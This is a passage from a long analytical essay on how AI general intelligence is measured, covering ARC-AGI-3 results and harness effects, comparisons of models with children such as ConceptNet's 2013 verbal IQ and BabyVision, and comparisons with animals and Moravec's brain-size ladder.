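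The leaderboard contains another sign that a test of new puzzles can measure something fairly narrow. On ARC-AGI-2, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7%. On ARC-AGI-3, Sonnet scored 72.4% and Inkling 2.6%. Both models could infer unfamiliar rules from examples, but only Sonnet could do it when it had to explore. Some of the gap may come from different harnesses, which ARC Prize doesn't list on the leaderboard page, but the ARC-AGI-2 results alone gave no reason to expect such a large gap.

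Systems built for the contest also did well. In the public competition, where entries had to run without an internet connection, the team Tufa Labs won with 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3. The runner-up, Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model, finished 1.4 points behind, according to the press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. On ARC-AGI-2, Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, very small by current standards, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard after training from scratch. That score does not mean the model is a third of the way to general intelligence, so how strongly a score counts as evidence of generality depends on the kind of system that achieved it.

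GPT-6 Astra is a general-purpose model, so if the improvement reflected a large gain in general ability, we'd expect Astra to be much better than its predecessor at many other things. The evidence is mixed. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's broad index, the same as the model it replaced. It did better at long pieces of knowledge work and gave far fewer made-up answers, but did worse on a test of economically valuable tasks and at reading long documents. Kamradt, quoted in OpenAI's launch post, nevertheless called Astra a "meaningful step change" in how well models handle new environments and how efficiently they learn them.

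These assessments are compatible, because a model could become much better at exploring a strange system and remembering what it found without improving on exams that require neither. This would be a real advance in one important part of general intelligence. Training on similar games could have produced some of it, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much without knowing what the company trained the model on.

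The best test would be to try the same model on unfamiliar games of a different kind. GPT-5.6 Sol had already won a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game that came out after its training data ended, as OpenAI noted. This is encouraging, but the game is a sequel, and the model's training data certainly included a great deal about the original. A stronger test would use real-time games, or ones where luck matters, since every ARC-AGI-3 game has fixed mechanics and a definite goal.

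### The charge of moving the goalposts

ARC Prize responded to the 99.9% score by saying it was not claiming Astra was AGI. Anyone who had followed the test since the spring could easily see this as changing the standard after it had been met.

People tend to stop counting something as intelligence once a machine can do it, a pattern known as the AI effect. Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the best-known version, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Hofstadter's change of mind about chess is a defensible example. The effect is a mistake only when people change the standard merely because a machine has met it.

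ARC Prize had given people some reason to expect a different response. In April, the news site Semafor ran the headline *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. In a post about its human study, the foundation wrote "We do not yet have AGI" and called the data "the receipt", but that evidence was out of date by September.

But the foundation's position hadn't changed. The Decoder quoted it as writing, when it presented the 2025 preview, that there was no AGI as long as a gap remained between human and AI learning. That doesn't imply that closing the gap on one test would mean AGI had arrived, and ARC Prize also said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It says its purpose is to build tests that show the remaining gap between people and AI, so when machines close one gap, it looks for the next.

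This approach has a weakness, though, because the designers choose tasks that people can do and current machines can't. A very low first score is therefore partly a result of that choice, and is weak evidence of how far machines trail people in general. If failures count against AGI but passes never count in favour, the series could go on forever without showing whether AGI has arrived.

When OpenAI's o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, Chollet wrote that AGI would be here when it became impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. On this view, the evidence of progress is how hard it is to find the next test and how long that test lasts before AI solves it. In a comment that Willison (2024) reproduced, Chollet said that models had taken four years to go from 0% to 5% on ARC-AGI-1, before o3 reached 75.7%. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to 99.9%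 in a little over five months. The tests are lasting for less time, as we'd expect if the gap between people and AI were closing, although developers also put far more effort into a famous test than into an obscure one. The Decoder attributed the fall of the earlier versions partly to solvers built specially for them.

The next version may not fit Chollet's criterion, because many people would struggle with it too. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027 to measure what it calls the invention gap, using tasks that require new ideas rather than the application of known ones. If ordinary people can solve these tasks and leading models can't, the result will still be evidence that machines haven't reached the human level, but a low machine score won't show this if most people fail too. How the scores can be interpreted will therefore depend largely on how the foundation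 chooses its human baseline.

### What a loss shows

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. By then it had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous problem about networks that mathematicians had been trying to solve since the 1970s. The conjecture says that in any network of points and lines where no single line is the only connection between two parts, you can always choose loops that together run along every line exactly twice.

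In May, Son warned in *ARC Prize benchmark reveals AI systems score under 1%* that people wrongly credit AI systems with humanlike intelligence. The warning is fair, and much the same as Brooks's. However, the low scores were a poor guide to what the models lacked. Anyone who took them as a measure of general intelligence would have expected a model that could do very little, yet changing only the memory settings tripled a score two months later.

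The score also depends on how many actions an agent uses, so 7.8% isn't the share of games solved. Alberto misread it that way in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, asking how such a capable model could solve fewer than one in ten of the games. An agent that finished every level of every game but used 3.6 times as many actions as people would score (1/3.6)², or 7.7%. Sol failed many levels outright, but the score alone doesn't show that. Alberto judged the trend better, predicting in July that models would saturate the test by the end of the year.

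A win is stronger evidence about a system's abilities than a loss. If a system learns a new game under fair conditions, it can at least learn that game. If it fails, the cause may be the model, the harness or the way the model receives the picture, and a different setup may work better. The loss is still useful to anyone who plans to use the system in the same setup. People with general intelligence often lose at games, so one loss at one game isn't good evidence of a gap in general ability, but repeated failures in several setups at things almost every adult can do would be good evidence of one.

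The proof also doesn't show that the May and July failures were unimportant. GPT-5.6 Sol could do research mathematics but was bad at learning small games with the memory it had. That combination would be very odd in a person, which is another reason not to use either result to place the model on a human scale.

Earlier models have had similar trouble with old games. *Playing With AI*, a study from early 2026, tested versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on Zork, a text adventure from 1977 in which the player types commands to explore an underground world. The models earned less than 10% of the 350 available points on average, and the best, Claude Opus 4.5, earned about 75. Neither detailed instructions nor extra thinking time helped, and the models often repeated commands that had already failed.

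Complete solutions to Zork have been online for decades, so unfamiliarity can't have been the problem. The models seem to have had trouble using what had happened earlier in a long game, a limitation similar to the one the standard harness imposed on GPT-5.6 Sol. But the study covers models from late 2025. By July 2026, Sol had finished Pokémon FireRed, a much longer game, working only from the picture on the screen.

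The best-known loss came even earlier, in June 2025, when Robert Caruso, an engineer at the software company Citrix, had ChatGPT play Video Chess, a 1979 game for the Atari 2600 console, on its beginner level. ChatGPT mixed up rooks and bishops, repeatedly lost track of where the pieces stood, and lost badly. Most headlines said only that "ChatGPT" had lost, but news reports named the model as GPT-4o, which answered without a long stretch of private reasoning first. OpenAI was already selling o3, a model that did reason first, but Caruso's test didn't include it.

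GPT-4o lost to a four-kilobyte chess cartridge in one person's informal experiment. The loss is fair evidence that GPT-4o was bad at keeping a chess position in mind over a whole game. But we can learn almost nothing about general intelligence from it, because ranking the two by the result would put a cartridge that could only play chess above GPT-4o.

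## Comparisons with children

Saying that an AI is as smart as a four-year-old uses a single age to summarize many abilities. This works fairly well for children because their abilities grow together, but a machine's may not. Ranking GPT-4o below a chess cartridge because it lost one game also reduces many abilities to one measure, though few people would accept that ranking.

### Mental age

The French psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published the first practical intelligence test in 1905, to find schoolchildren who needed extra help. By 1908 they had sorted its tasks by the age at which most children could do them, so an examiner could give each child a mental age, the age at which the average child gets the same score. A seven-year-old who scores like an average five-year-old has a mental age of five. In 1912, the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing mental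 age by actual age. The original IQ was this ratio multiplied by 100, so the seven-year-old's IQ would be 5/7 × 100, or about 71. Modern tests instead compare children with others of the same age and set the average at 100.

Between the ages of three and ten, nearly every child gets better at talking, counting, drawing, remembering and guessing what other people think. Someone who knows only that a child has a mental age of four can therefore reasonably guess at abilities the test didn't measure. In the invented example below, a child and a machine take five subtests, and each result is the age at which the average child does equally well.

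| Subtest | Child | Machine |
|---|---:|---:|
| Vocabulary | 4 | 8 |
| Finding similarities | 4 | 7 |
| General knowledge | 4 | 3 |
| Explaining why | 4 | 1 |
| Following a story | 4 | 1 |
| Average | 4 | 4 |

The child scored at age four on all five subtests. The machine's average is also four, but it didn't score at age four on any subtest, and its score on a typical one was 2.8 years away from that average. Four would be a good guess for the child's score on a sixth subtest, but it would be hard to guess the machine's.

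Changes in the average are misleading too. Suppose the machine's developers add a bigger dictionary and its vocabulary result rises from 8 to 16. Its average rises from 4 to 5.6 years, even though its other four abilities haven't changed. A child whose mental age rose that much would have improved at almost everything.

### Stages of development

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget divided childhood into stages, each with its own way of thinking. In his scheme, babies learn through their senses and movements until about two. From two to seven, children use words and images but are easily misled by appearances. They reason logically about concrete things from about seven, and about abstract ones from about eleven. In his best-known test, an adult pours water from a wide glass into a tall, thin one. Younger children usually say there is now more water, while older ones say the amount is the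 same.

Piaget himself noticed that a new stage doesn't change a child's reasoning in every area at once, which limits what even a well-chosen test can tell us about the child. Children typically understand that reshaping a ball of clay doesn't change the amount of clay, but take another year or two to understand that it doesn't change the weight, although the logic is the same. Later researchers also found some abilities much earlier than he had. Piaget thought that babies first show they know hidden objects still exist at around eight months, when they begin to search for them. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments that found signs of this knowledge at three to four months.

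Performance also depends heavily on knowledge of the subject. In a small 1978 study, the psychologist Michelene Chi compared children of about ten who were good at chess with adults who were weaker players. The children remembered chess positions better, but the adults remembered longer strings of digits, so which group seemed more mature depended on the test.

Many developmental psychologists now think a single stage only roughly describes even a child. But a ten-year-old chess player with an adult's memory for positions is still recognisably ten in most other ways. Machines can be much more uneven. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox.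 He argued that perception and movement feel effortless because they evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and people aren't very good at it.

Moravec's paradox is a problem for claims that a machine has reached a particular stage of human development, because machines have partly reversed the order in which children gain abilities. Children can walk across a room years before they learn chess, but computers could play chess long before robots could walk across a room reliably. An "adult" level of performance at one task is therefore no reason to think a machine has the abilities that children develop earlier.

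Moravec's paradox is best treated as a warning that the order of difficulty can differ between children and machines, rather than as a law. People remember the surprising cases, but plenty of tasks are easy for both or hard for both. Computer vision has also improved enormously since 1988. Researchers have to test where the order differs.

### How ConceptNet became a four-year-old

In July 2013, news outlets around the world reported that a computer was as smart as a four-year-old. The system was ConceptNet 4, an MIT collection of everyday facts contributed by volunteers over the web. Each fact links two ideas by one of about 20 relations, as in "a fawn is a deer". The system could also compress this collection mathematically, which let it guess links that nobody had entered.

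Stellan Ohlsson, Robert Sloan and their colleagues at the University of Illinois at Chicago (UIC) gave the AI system the verbal half of a standard IQ test for children aged four to seven. They published the full results later, in *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test* (2015). The test has five verbal subtests. On each, the average for a child's age group is 10 and the standard deviation is 3, so about one child in six scores 7 or lower and about one in six scores 13 or higher. The real questions are secret, so the researchers made up the examples in the table.

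| Subtest | Example | ConceptNet's score as a four-year-old |
|---|---|---:|
| Vocabulary | What is a house? | 13 |
| Similarities | Pen and pencil are both ... | 13 |
| Information | Where can you find a penguin? | 10 |
| Word Reasoning | You can see through it. It is square and you can open it. | 7 |
| Comprehension | Why do people shake hands? | 7 |

Examiners work out a verbal IQ from three of the five subtests. The standard three gave ConceptNet an IQ of 100, the average for a child who had just turned four. The same answers would give a five-year-old an IQ of 88 and a seven-year-old an IQ of 72. The result also depended on which subtests the researchers used. ConceptNet's three worst would have put it at the 21st percentile of four-year-olds, and its three best at the 79th.

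The scores also don't show how strange the wrong answers were. ConceptNet was told that an animal has a mane if it is male, lives in Africa and is a big yellowish-brown cat, and its five best guesses were dog, farm, creature, home and cat. It answered "refrigerator" when asked where your food goes after you swallow it. A four-year-old could also get these questions wrong, but would be unlikely to guess that an animal was a farm.

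ConceptNet needed extra code, fewer than 500 lines, which the researchers wrote themselves. One routine handled questions about colour, because ConceptNet had answered nearly all of them with "blue". Another removed some of the words that the system extracted from a question. Without it, the top answer for what happens when people shake hands was an epileptic fit. The IQ of 100 therefore reflects both ConceptNet and this code, much as a model's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on its harness.

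Ohlsson and colleagues state that the results do not show that ConceptNet had the verbal abilities of a four-year-old, citing common sense and the variation between subtests. They recommend the test as a way to compare AI systems and find their weak points. The warning was less prominent in 2013, when the team's preliminary papers were titled *Verbal IQ of a Four-Year Old Achieved by an AI System*. That title is accurate if read as referring only to a verbal IQ score.

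UIC's press release, *Computer smart as a 4-year-old* (Galatzer-Levy, 2013), left out this qualification. The release came out on July 15, 2013, two days before the conference talk, and its second paragraph described the system as about as smart as the average four-year-old. Further down, it included Sloan's caveats that such uneven scores in a child might be a symptom that something was wrong, and that programs able to answer comprehension questions like an eight-year-old were still very far off.

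The Independent repeated the headline's comparison, and The Journal, an Irish news site, turned it into a story about how limited computers were, though both mentioned the uneven scores. After the conference, UIC ran almost the same text under the opposite headline, *Artificial intelligence no match for 4-year-old*, but kept the sentence that called the system about as smart as a 4-year-old. The same test result could support either headline because neither specified which abilities were being compared.

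Rebuttals appeared within days. Slate's *No, Artificial Intelligence Is Not as Smart as a 4-Year-Old Child* pointed out that ConceptNet had done well on exactly the parts of the test that one would expect to suit a database of words. It also made Moravec's point, without naming it, that computers could play chess and win the quiz show Jeopardy!, but that recognising a chessboard and moving the pieces without knocking others over remained unsolved. A ruder article from the science site io9, Gizmodo's *No, we didn't just create an AI that's as smart as a 4-year old*, estimated that a machine truly as smart as a child was 25 to 50 years away.

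The rebuttals were right about what the test showed, but the forecasts were less clearly right. Within about ten years, language models could explain why people shake hands or wear sunscreen. It is hard to say whether io9 was wrong, because being as smart as a child may include many other abilities. Sloan's forecast is much easier to check because it was about a particular kind of question, and "very far" turned out to be about a decade.

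### False beliefs

A later claim concerned a single ability that psychologists had studied in children for decades. In a false-belief test, the child has to predict what someone will think when that person lacks information the child has. For example, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn that she can't see into, and she reads its label, which says "chocolate". The child is asked what Sam believes is in the bag. Very young children tend to say popcorn, because they know that is what's inside. Most children pass simple versions of the test by about five.

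In February 2023, Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, reported that a version of GPT-3.5 had solved 93% of a set of theory-of-mind tasks, which he compared to the performance of nine-year-olds. In one task, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model has to say what she believes is inside. Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, replied within weeks in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. When he made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, the model still said she would believe the bag contained chocolate. It also answered incorrectly in a version where Sam couldn't read.

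Ullman's test works like the altered Atari games, because a system that had only learned how these stories normally end would keep giving the usual answer. He argued that such failures should outweigh a high average score.

Kosinski's final paper, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), took much of this into account. It had 40 tasks of eight scenarios each. In one scenario a character held a false belief, in three close variants the character knew the truth, and the other four reversed these. A model got credit for a task only if it answered all eight correctly. A model with an independent 90% chance of getting each scenario right would be expected to solve only 0.9^8, or about 43%, of the tasks.

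Under this rule, the GPT-3.5 version that had seemed comparable to a nine-year-old solved 20%. GPT-4 solved 75%, which Kosinski described as matching six-year-olds in earlier studies. Only the test had changed between the two papers, so the GPT-3.5 result shows how much an age label can depend on the details of scoring. The children in the earlier studies had not faced the same eight scenarios or the same rule, which made the comparison indirect and, if anything, unfair to GPT-4.

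Other studies have since made it less likely that the result depended on the wording of the tests. James Strachan and colleagues (2024) gave several kinds of test to language models and 1,907 people. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on false beliefs, hints and misdirection, but worse at recognising when somebody had accidentally said something tactless. Further tests suggested that it often had the right explanation but avoided giving it as a definite answer. Max van Duijn and colleagues (2023) tested models and children aged 7 to 10 on harder tasks of this type, and the best models often outscored the children.

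These models are all old, so their failures don't show what current models can do. The studies support the limited claim that by 2024 a language model could track who knew what in a short written story about as well as a schoolchild. The tests did not cover other ways a six-year-old uses this ability, such as keeping a secret, comforting a friend or cheating at cards.

### From preschooler to PhD

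Forecasters have also compared successive models to students at different stages of school. The best-known example is *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He wrote that AI had advanced from about the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-schooler in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He expected another jump of the same size by 2027, which would produce models able to do the work of an AI researcher.

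The forecast rests on three trends. The computing power used for training was growing roughly threefold a year, or about half an order of magnitude. Better algorithms, which get more out of each computation, added about another half an order of magnitude. Together these two trends give a factor of ten a year, or 10,000 over four years. The third trend, which he called "unhobbling", came from removing obvious handicaps, for example by letting a chatbot use tools and work through a long task.

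Aschenbrenner could roughly estimate the first two trends from data, but he based the school labels on his own judgement of what each model could do. No measurement shows that a 10,000-fold increase in effective computing is equivalent to 13 years of growing up, or that the next 10,000-fold increase will be too. If a preschooler is four and a high-schooler 17, models gained a little over three years of mental age per calendar year, and would reach 30 after another four years. But people's average scores on intelligence tests stop rising in early adulthood, so a mental age of 30 doesn't exist. From about the level GPT-4 had supposedly reached, the labels have to refer to qualifications instead of ages, and a doctorate is evidence of years of work in one specialism.

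OpenAI's executives used similar labels but assigned them differently. In June 2024, Mira Murati, then the company's chief technology officer, compared GPT-3 to a toddler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler, and expected PhD-level intelligence at specific tasks within a couple of years. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-3 had been like talking to a high-school student, GPT-4 like a college student and GPT-5 like a PhD-level expert in any subject. Aschenbrenner's chart put GPT-3 at the level of an elementary-school pupil. All three ranked the models in the same order, but their labels for GPT-3 ranged from toddler to high-school student.

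In the Lawfare article *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) called Aschenbrenner's comparison of AI models to high-schoolers the first of several leaps of faith in his argument. Few high-schoolers could write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, Kannegieter wrote, but almost any could be trusted not to invent court cases for a legal brief or recommend glue as a pizza ingredient. He also argued that if models were as smart as high-schoolers, they would already be doing far more of the jobs that high-schoolers can do. More generally, he objected that plotting human and machine intelligence on the same axis hides the differences between them.

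Some of the article is out of date. Kannegieter cited a best score of 43% on the first ARC puzzles, against 84% for people, as evidence that models could not reason. OpenAI's o3 easily beat that score in December, and models have since proved major open conjectures. But the objection to the shared axis doesn't depend on these examples. A model that can do research mathematics but makes mistakes a teenager wouldn't is even harder to place on that axis than GPT-4 was.

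Comparing GPT-2 to a preschooler leaves out the child's most important ability, which is learning. Over 20 years, a child who can't yet tie a shoelace may become a researcher, mostly by using abilities already present at age four. GPT-2 could do nothing comparable. It never grew into GPT-4; OpenAI trained later models separately, with more data and computing power. People know roughly what comes after age four because nearly every earlier child has gone through it, but there is no similar record for language models.

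Aschenbrenner acknowledged that GPT-4 was uneven, much better than smart high-schoolers at some things and unable to do others, and he thought most of the gaps came from handicaps that developers could remove. The jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores when models could keep their reasoning is a good example. But a label like "smart high-schooler" is hard to test if it describes what a model could do after improvements that nobody has made yet, because the model's present failures can't count against it.

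The best defence of the ladder is that it roughly summarises real progress. GPT-2 could barely produce a few plausible sentences, while GPT-4 could write working code and do well in college exams. "Preschooler to high-schooler" gives a reader who has never seen a benchmark a fair idea of how large that improvement felt. The order of the models is also well supported, since benchmark scores tend to rise together from one generation to the next. Someone who took the ladder seriously in 2024 would have been less surprised by 2026 than someone who relied on Kannegieter's list of failures.

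This evidence supports the claim that models were improving quickly at a wide range of tasks. The labels also imply that a model has the other abilities of a person at that level, including untested ones, but the evidence doesn't support this. A forecaster could leave out the labels and lose very little, because the trends in computing power and test scores would be the same.

### Testing models and children on the same tasks

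Researchers can avoid much of this guesswork by giving children and models the same questions. BabyVision, a test from January 2026, has 388 picture questions that require little language or knowledge. The tasks include choosing the piece that completes a pattern, following a tangled line to its end, and counting the blocks in a pile. The basic types of question come from textbooks for children under 12 and from tests of visual development.

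Eighty children from one school, 20 each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12, took a 20-question version of a longer test in a 45-minute class period. Most of the leading models scored well below the average three-year-old. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the best of them, beat the three-year-olds but was about 20 percentage points, or four questions, behind the six-year-olds. Sixteen adults with university degrees took the full test and averaged 94.1%, compared with 49.7% for Gemini.

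Gemini's results varied widely by task. It scored 83.3% on one type of question about following lines through crossings and 13.2% on another that involved connecting lines. On counting blocks in three dimensions it scored 20.5%, while the adults got every question right. "Between three and six" therefore describes Gemini's visual ability poorly, just as "four" did for the machine in the invented example.

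According to the paper's abstract, models consistently fail at tasks that even three-year-olds solve effortlessly, which goes further than the data. Adults missed one in five of the questions that involved finding two identical items, so some of the test can't be effortless for a three-year-old. News coverage simplified the result further. The Decoder ran the headline *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, although the youngest children in the study were three and the best model outscored them on average. The comparison made machines look too weak, unlike one with children in 2013 that had made a machine look too capable.

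The gap then shrank quickly. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published *Kimi K3*, a description of its model, on Hugging Face alongside the model itself. The description includes results for several newer models that could write and run Python programs while answering. The table lists these results beside the January scores.

| Model or group | Reported in 2026 | Could run Python | BabyVision score |
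|---|---|---|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January | no | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | January | no | 34.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January | no | 49.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July | yes | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | July | yes | 83.6% |
| Kimi K3 | July | yes | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | yes | 88.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July | yes | 90.5% |
| Adults | January | no | 94.1% |

Within about six months, the gap between the best model and the adults fell from 44 percentage points to less than four. Some of the gain must come from better models and some from Python, which lets a model enlarge part of a picture or measure it exactly. Alibaba Cloud lists 36.5% for Kimi K2.5, the predecessor of Kimi K3, but the two models' scores don't show how much each change contributed. The children and adults had no tools like Python, but a person can look at a detail more closely without writing a program, so letting a model enlarge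 the picture may make the comparison fairer.

Fable 5's score of 90.5% can't be reliably converted into an age, because the children answered only 20 of the 388 questions and there is no children's average for the full test. Fable 5 may also score above the 12-year-olds on most types of question and below the three-year-olds on a few, which a total score would not show.

*ResVision* (AllSpark Team, November 2026) helps to explain why a model can fail at something that looks easy. A vision-language model divides a picture into small patches and turns them into visual tokens, the lists of numbers it works with. The team asked Qwen 3.8 Flash Next to count the objects in a row spread over ten tokens. With fewer than one object per token, it was right at least 93% of the time. With exactly one per token, this fell to about 27%, and with more than one it was never right. But a simple classifier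 trained on the same tokens recovered the correct number every time, which shows that the model had received the information and failed to use it.

A young child who miscounts has usually lost track or skipped a number word, whereas Qwen's errors depended on how tightly the objects were packed relative to its tokens. The same team found that resizing pictures and showing each enlarged detail next to the whole scene raised four models' average scores on 29 tests by 3.4 to 4.9 points, without further training. Since changing the size of the picture can help, it makes little sense to wait for a machine to outgrow a problem like this.

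Visual analogies are another case where children had a clear lead over earlier models. In *KiVA* (2025), Eunice Yiu and colleagues showed children aged three to five, adults and several models an object that changed in some way, for example by turning or doubling in number. They then asked what had changed, how it had changed and what the same rule would do to a new object. The models were fairly good at the first question, but much worse than the children at the other two. OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, did better with colour and size than with number, rotation and reflection. But o1 dates from 2024, and given the change in BabyVision scores, its results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

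### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison with children is sound when both sides do the same task under similar conditions and the conclusion is limited to that task. Researchers should state the children's ages, how many took part, and what help each side had. Identical conditions aren't always fair, because a three-year-old can't sit through 388 questions and a language model may need its instructions in writing. But researchers should report any differences and keep them too small to decide the result. Some studies in the Animal-AI environment, a set of virtual tasks based on animal experiments, come close to this standard because children played the same tasks as the machines.

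The results should also be reported one task at a time. "This model matches six-year-olds at paper folding and three-year-olds at mazes" would be a good finding if researchers had tested enough children on both. Developers could use it to decide what to work on, and parents could see that a model's skill at one task doesn't imply equal skill at another. To claim that a model has reached a child's developmental stage, researchers would also have to show that, across models, scores on these tasks predict performance on the other things children of that age can do.

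In 2013, ConceptNet's result could have been reported separately for each skill. Compared with four-year-olds, ConceptNet was above average at defining words and finding similarities, average at general knowledge, and below average at working out what a clue referred to and explaining why people do things.

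## Comparisons with animals

Animals sometimes beat people at laboratory tasks, but hardly anyone concludes that the animals are more intelligent. People draw that kind of conclusion much more readily when a machine wins a game, though the evidence is often similar.

### A chimpanzee and nine students

Inoue and Matsuzawa, in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), tested how well chimpanzees remember numerals they have seen for a fraction of a second. The six chimpanzees, three mothers and their young, had learned to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the main test, five numerals appeared in random places for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds, and then white squares covered them. The player had to touch the squares in numerical order. At 210 milliseconds there is no time to look around the screen, and guessing would succeed one time in 120 (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1).

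Ayumu, one of the young chimpanzees, was right about 79% of the time at 210 milliseconds, about as often as at the longer times. None of the nine university students came close to his accuracy at that duration. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than human adults, though Ayumu's mother, Ai, did worse than the average student.

Ayumu had practised for many sessions before he was compared with students who had not practised. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009), two people matched Ayumu after training on the task. Cook and Wilson (2010) gave two students 15,000 trials at 650 milliseconds, in 300 blocks of 50 over about 15 weeks. At the end of training the students scored 100% and 98%, and both later outperformed Ayumu. The economist Jason Collins wrote a post called "Chimps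 1, Humans 0" in 2012 and later retracted its conclusion in *Humans 1, Chimps 0*.

Researchers have also assigned chimpanzees a mental age, which varies with the test. Collins, Read, Manrique and Walker suggested in *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (2022) that chimpanzees' working memory matches that of children aged four to five. Christoph Voelter, quoted in SEED Lab's *New study on chimpanzee working memory*, compared them to seven-year-olds on a different task that needed little training.

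### Pigeons and the Monty Hall problem

In the Monty Hall problem, a prize is behind one of three doors. The player picks a door, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens one of the other two to show that it's empty. The player can then stay with the first choice or switch to the remaining door. Most people stay, even though the first choice is right only one time in three and switching wins the other two times.

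Herbranson and Schroeder (2010), in *Are Birds Smarter Than Mathematicians?*, gave six pigeons a version of the Monty Hall problem with three lit keys instead of doors and grain as the prize. After a bird pecked one key, a computer turned off a losing key and let the bird choose between the remaining two. The birds switched keys on 36% of trials on the first day and 96% on the thirtieth. Six students, who played for points on a touch screen and heard nothing about game shows, switched on 57% of their first 50 trials and 66% of their last 50.

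If a player switches on a share *s* of the trials, the expected share of wins is:

s × 2/3 + (1 − s) × 1/3

This gives the students a win rate of about 55% and the pigeons about 65%, when the best possible rate is 67%. The pigeons trained for 30 days with up to 100 trials a day and the students had only 200 trials in total, but the students had mostly stopped improving after the first 50. Pigeons in another laboratory later learned to switch only slightly more often than people, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

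When Herbranson and Schroeder reversed the odds so that staying won two-thirds of the time, another six pigeons learned to stay. The birds had evidently learned which choice won more often, and didn't need to understand why. The students switched about as often as switching won, a common habit that wins less often than always choosing the better option. Discover magazine attributed the pigeons' success to not over-thinking the problem. In *Choice behavior of pigeons (Columba livia), college students, and preschool children*, Mazur and Kahlbaugh (2012) suggested a simpler explanation, that players struggle to tell the two success rates apart even after many trials.

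The pigeons learned much as DQN learned Breakout, by repeating actions that had brought a reward. They are skilled at this problem, but few people would conclude that they understand probability in general. Pigeons can also learn to sort images of tissue into benign and malignant as accurately as experienced pathologists. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, a 2020 review, describes this as ordinary pattern recognition and a rather specific adaptation. Most people know enough about pigeons to reject the idea that these skills show general intelligence, but they know much less about what a new machine can't do.

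### A ladder made from brain sizes

Claims that a machine has reached the level of an insect or a mouse often rest on brain size rather than any test. Hans Moravec published the best-known calculation in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it fairly well and robot vision programs did a similar job. He measured computing power in millions of instructions per second (MIPS).

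1. The retina checks about a million points of an image for edges and movement, ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The human brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching its overall behaviour takes about 100 million MIPS.

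Smaller brains get proportionally smaller figures. The table combines the 1998 paper with Moravec's later plan for robots in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000).

| Computing power (MIPS) | Animal | What Moravec described at this level |
|---:|---|---|
| 100 | Housefly | A vehicle that follows roads |
| 1,000 | Guppy | A robot that maps a room in three dimensions |
| 5,000 | Lizard | A robot that people can program for almost any simple chore |
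| 100,000 | Mouse | A robot that adapts through reward and punishment |
| 5 million | Monkey | A robot that learns by rehearsing in a simulated world |
| 100 million | Human | A machine able to match overall human behaviour |

Moravec called the step from retina to brain a "risky extrapolation", and his own figures show how risky it was. He gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion. If he had scaled by number of neurons instead of by volume, his estimate for the brain would have been 1,000 times his estimate for the retina, or 1 million MIPS. Deep Blue, which he rated at 3 million MIPS for chess, would then have had three times the computing power of a human brain.

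Moravec used Deep Blue's win to support the calculation. The machine had about a thirtieth of the computing power he estimated for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and the same reasoning would have fitted almost any estimate well above Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, a chart of chess programs labels a rating of 800 "infant" and one of over 2,700 "world champion". Infants can't play chess, so the label can only have come from the idea that chess skill and human development belong on one scale.

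Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, made the ladder famous with charts of how much computing $1,000 would buy, marked with the levels of insect, mouse and human brains. In 1999 he estimated the human brain's capacity at 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. Computerwoche, a German computer magazine, lists his later forecasts, including 10^16 calculations a second for $1,000 in 2020 and a simulation of the entire human brain in 2025.

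Piekniewski (2024), in *Singularity missed*, accepts that computing power has risen but objects to the animal labels on the chart, because nobody has shown that a given computing speed is equivalent to a given brain. He doubts that brains belong on the chart at all, and puts the error in the labels at 23 years or more. The usual reply to this objection is that the labels may be a few years off but must belong somewhere on the curve.

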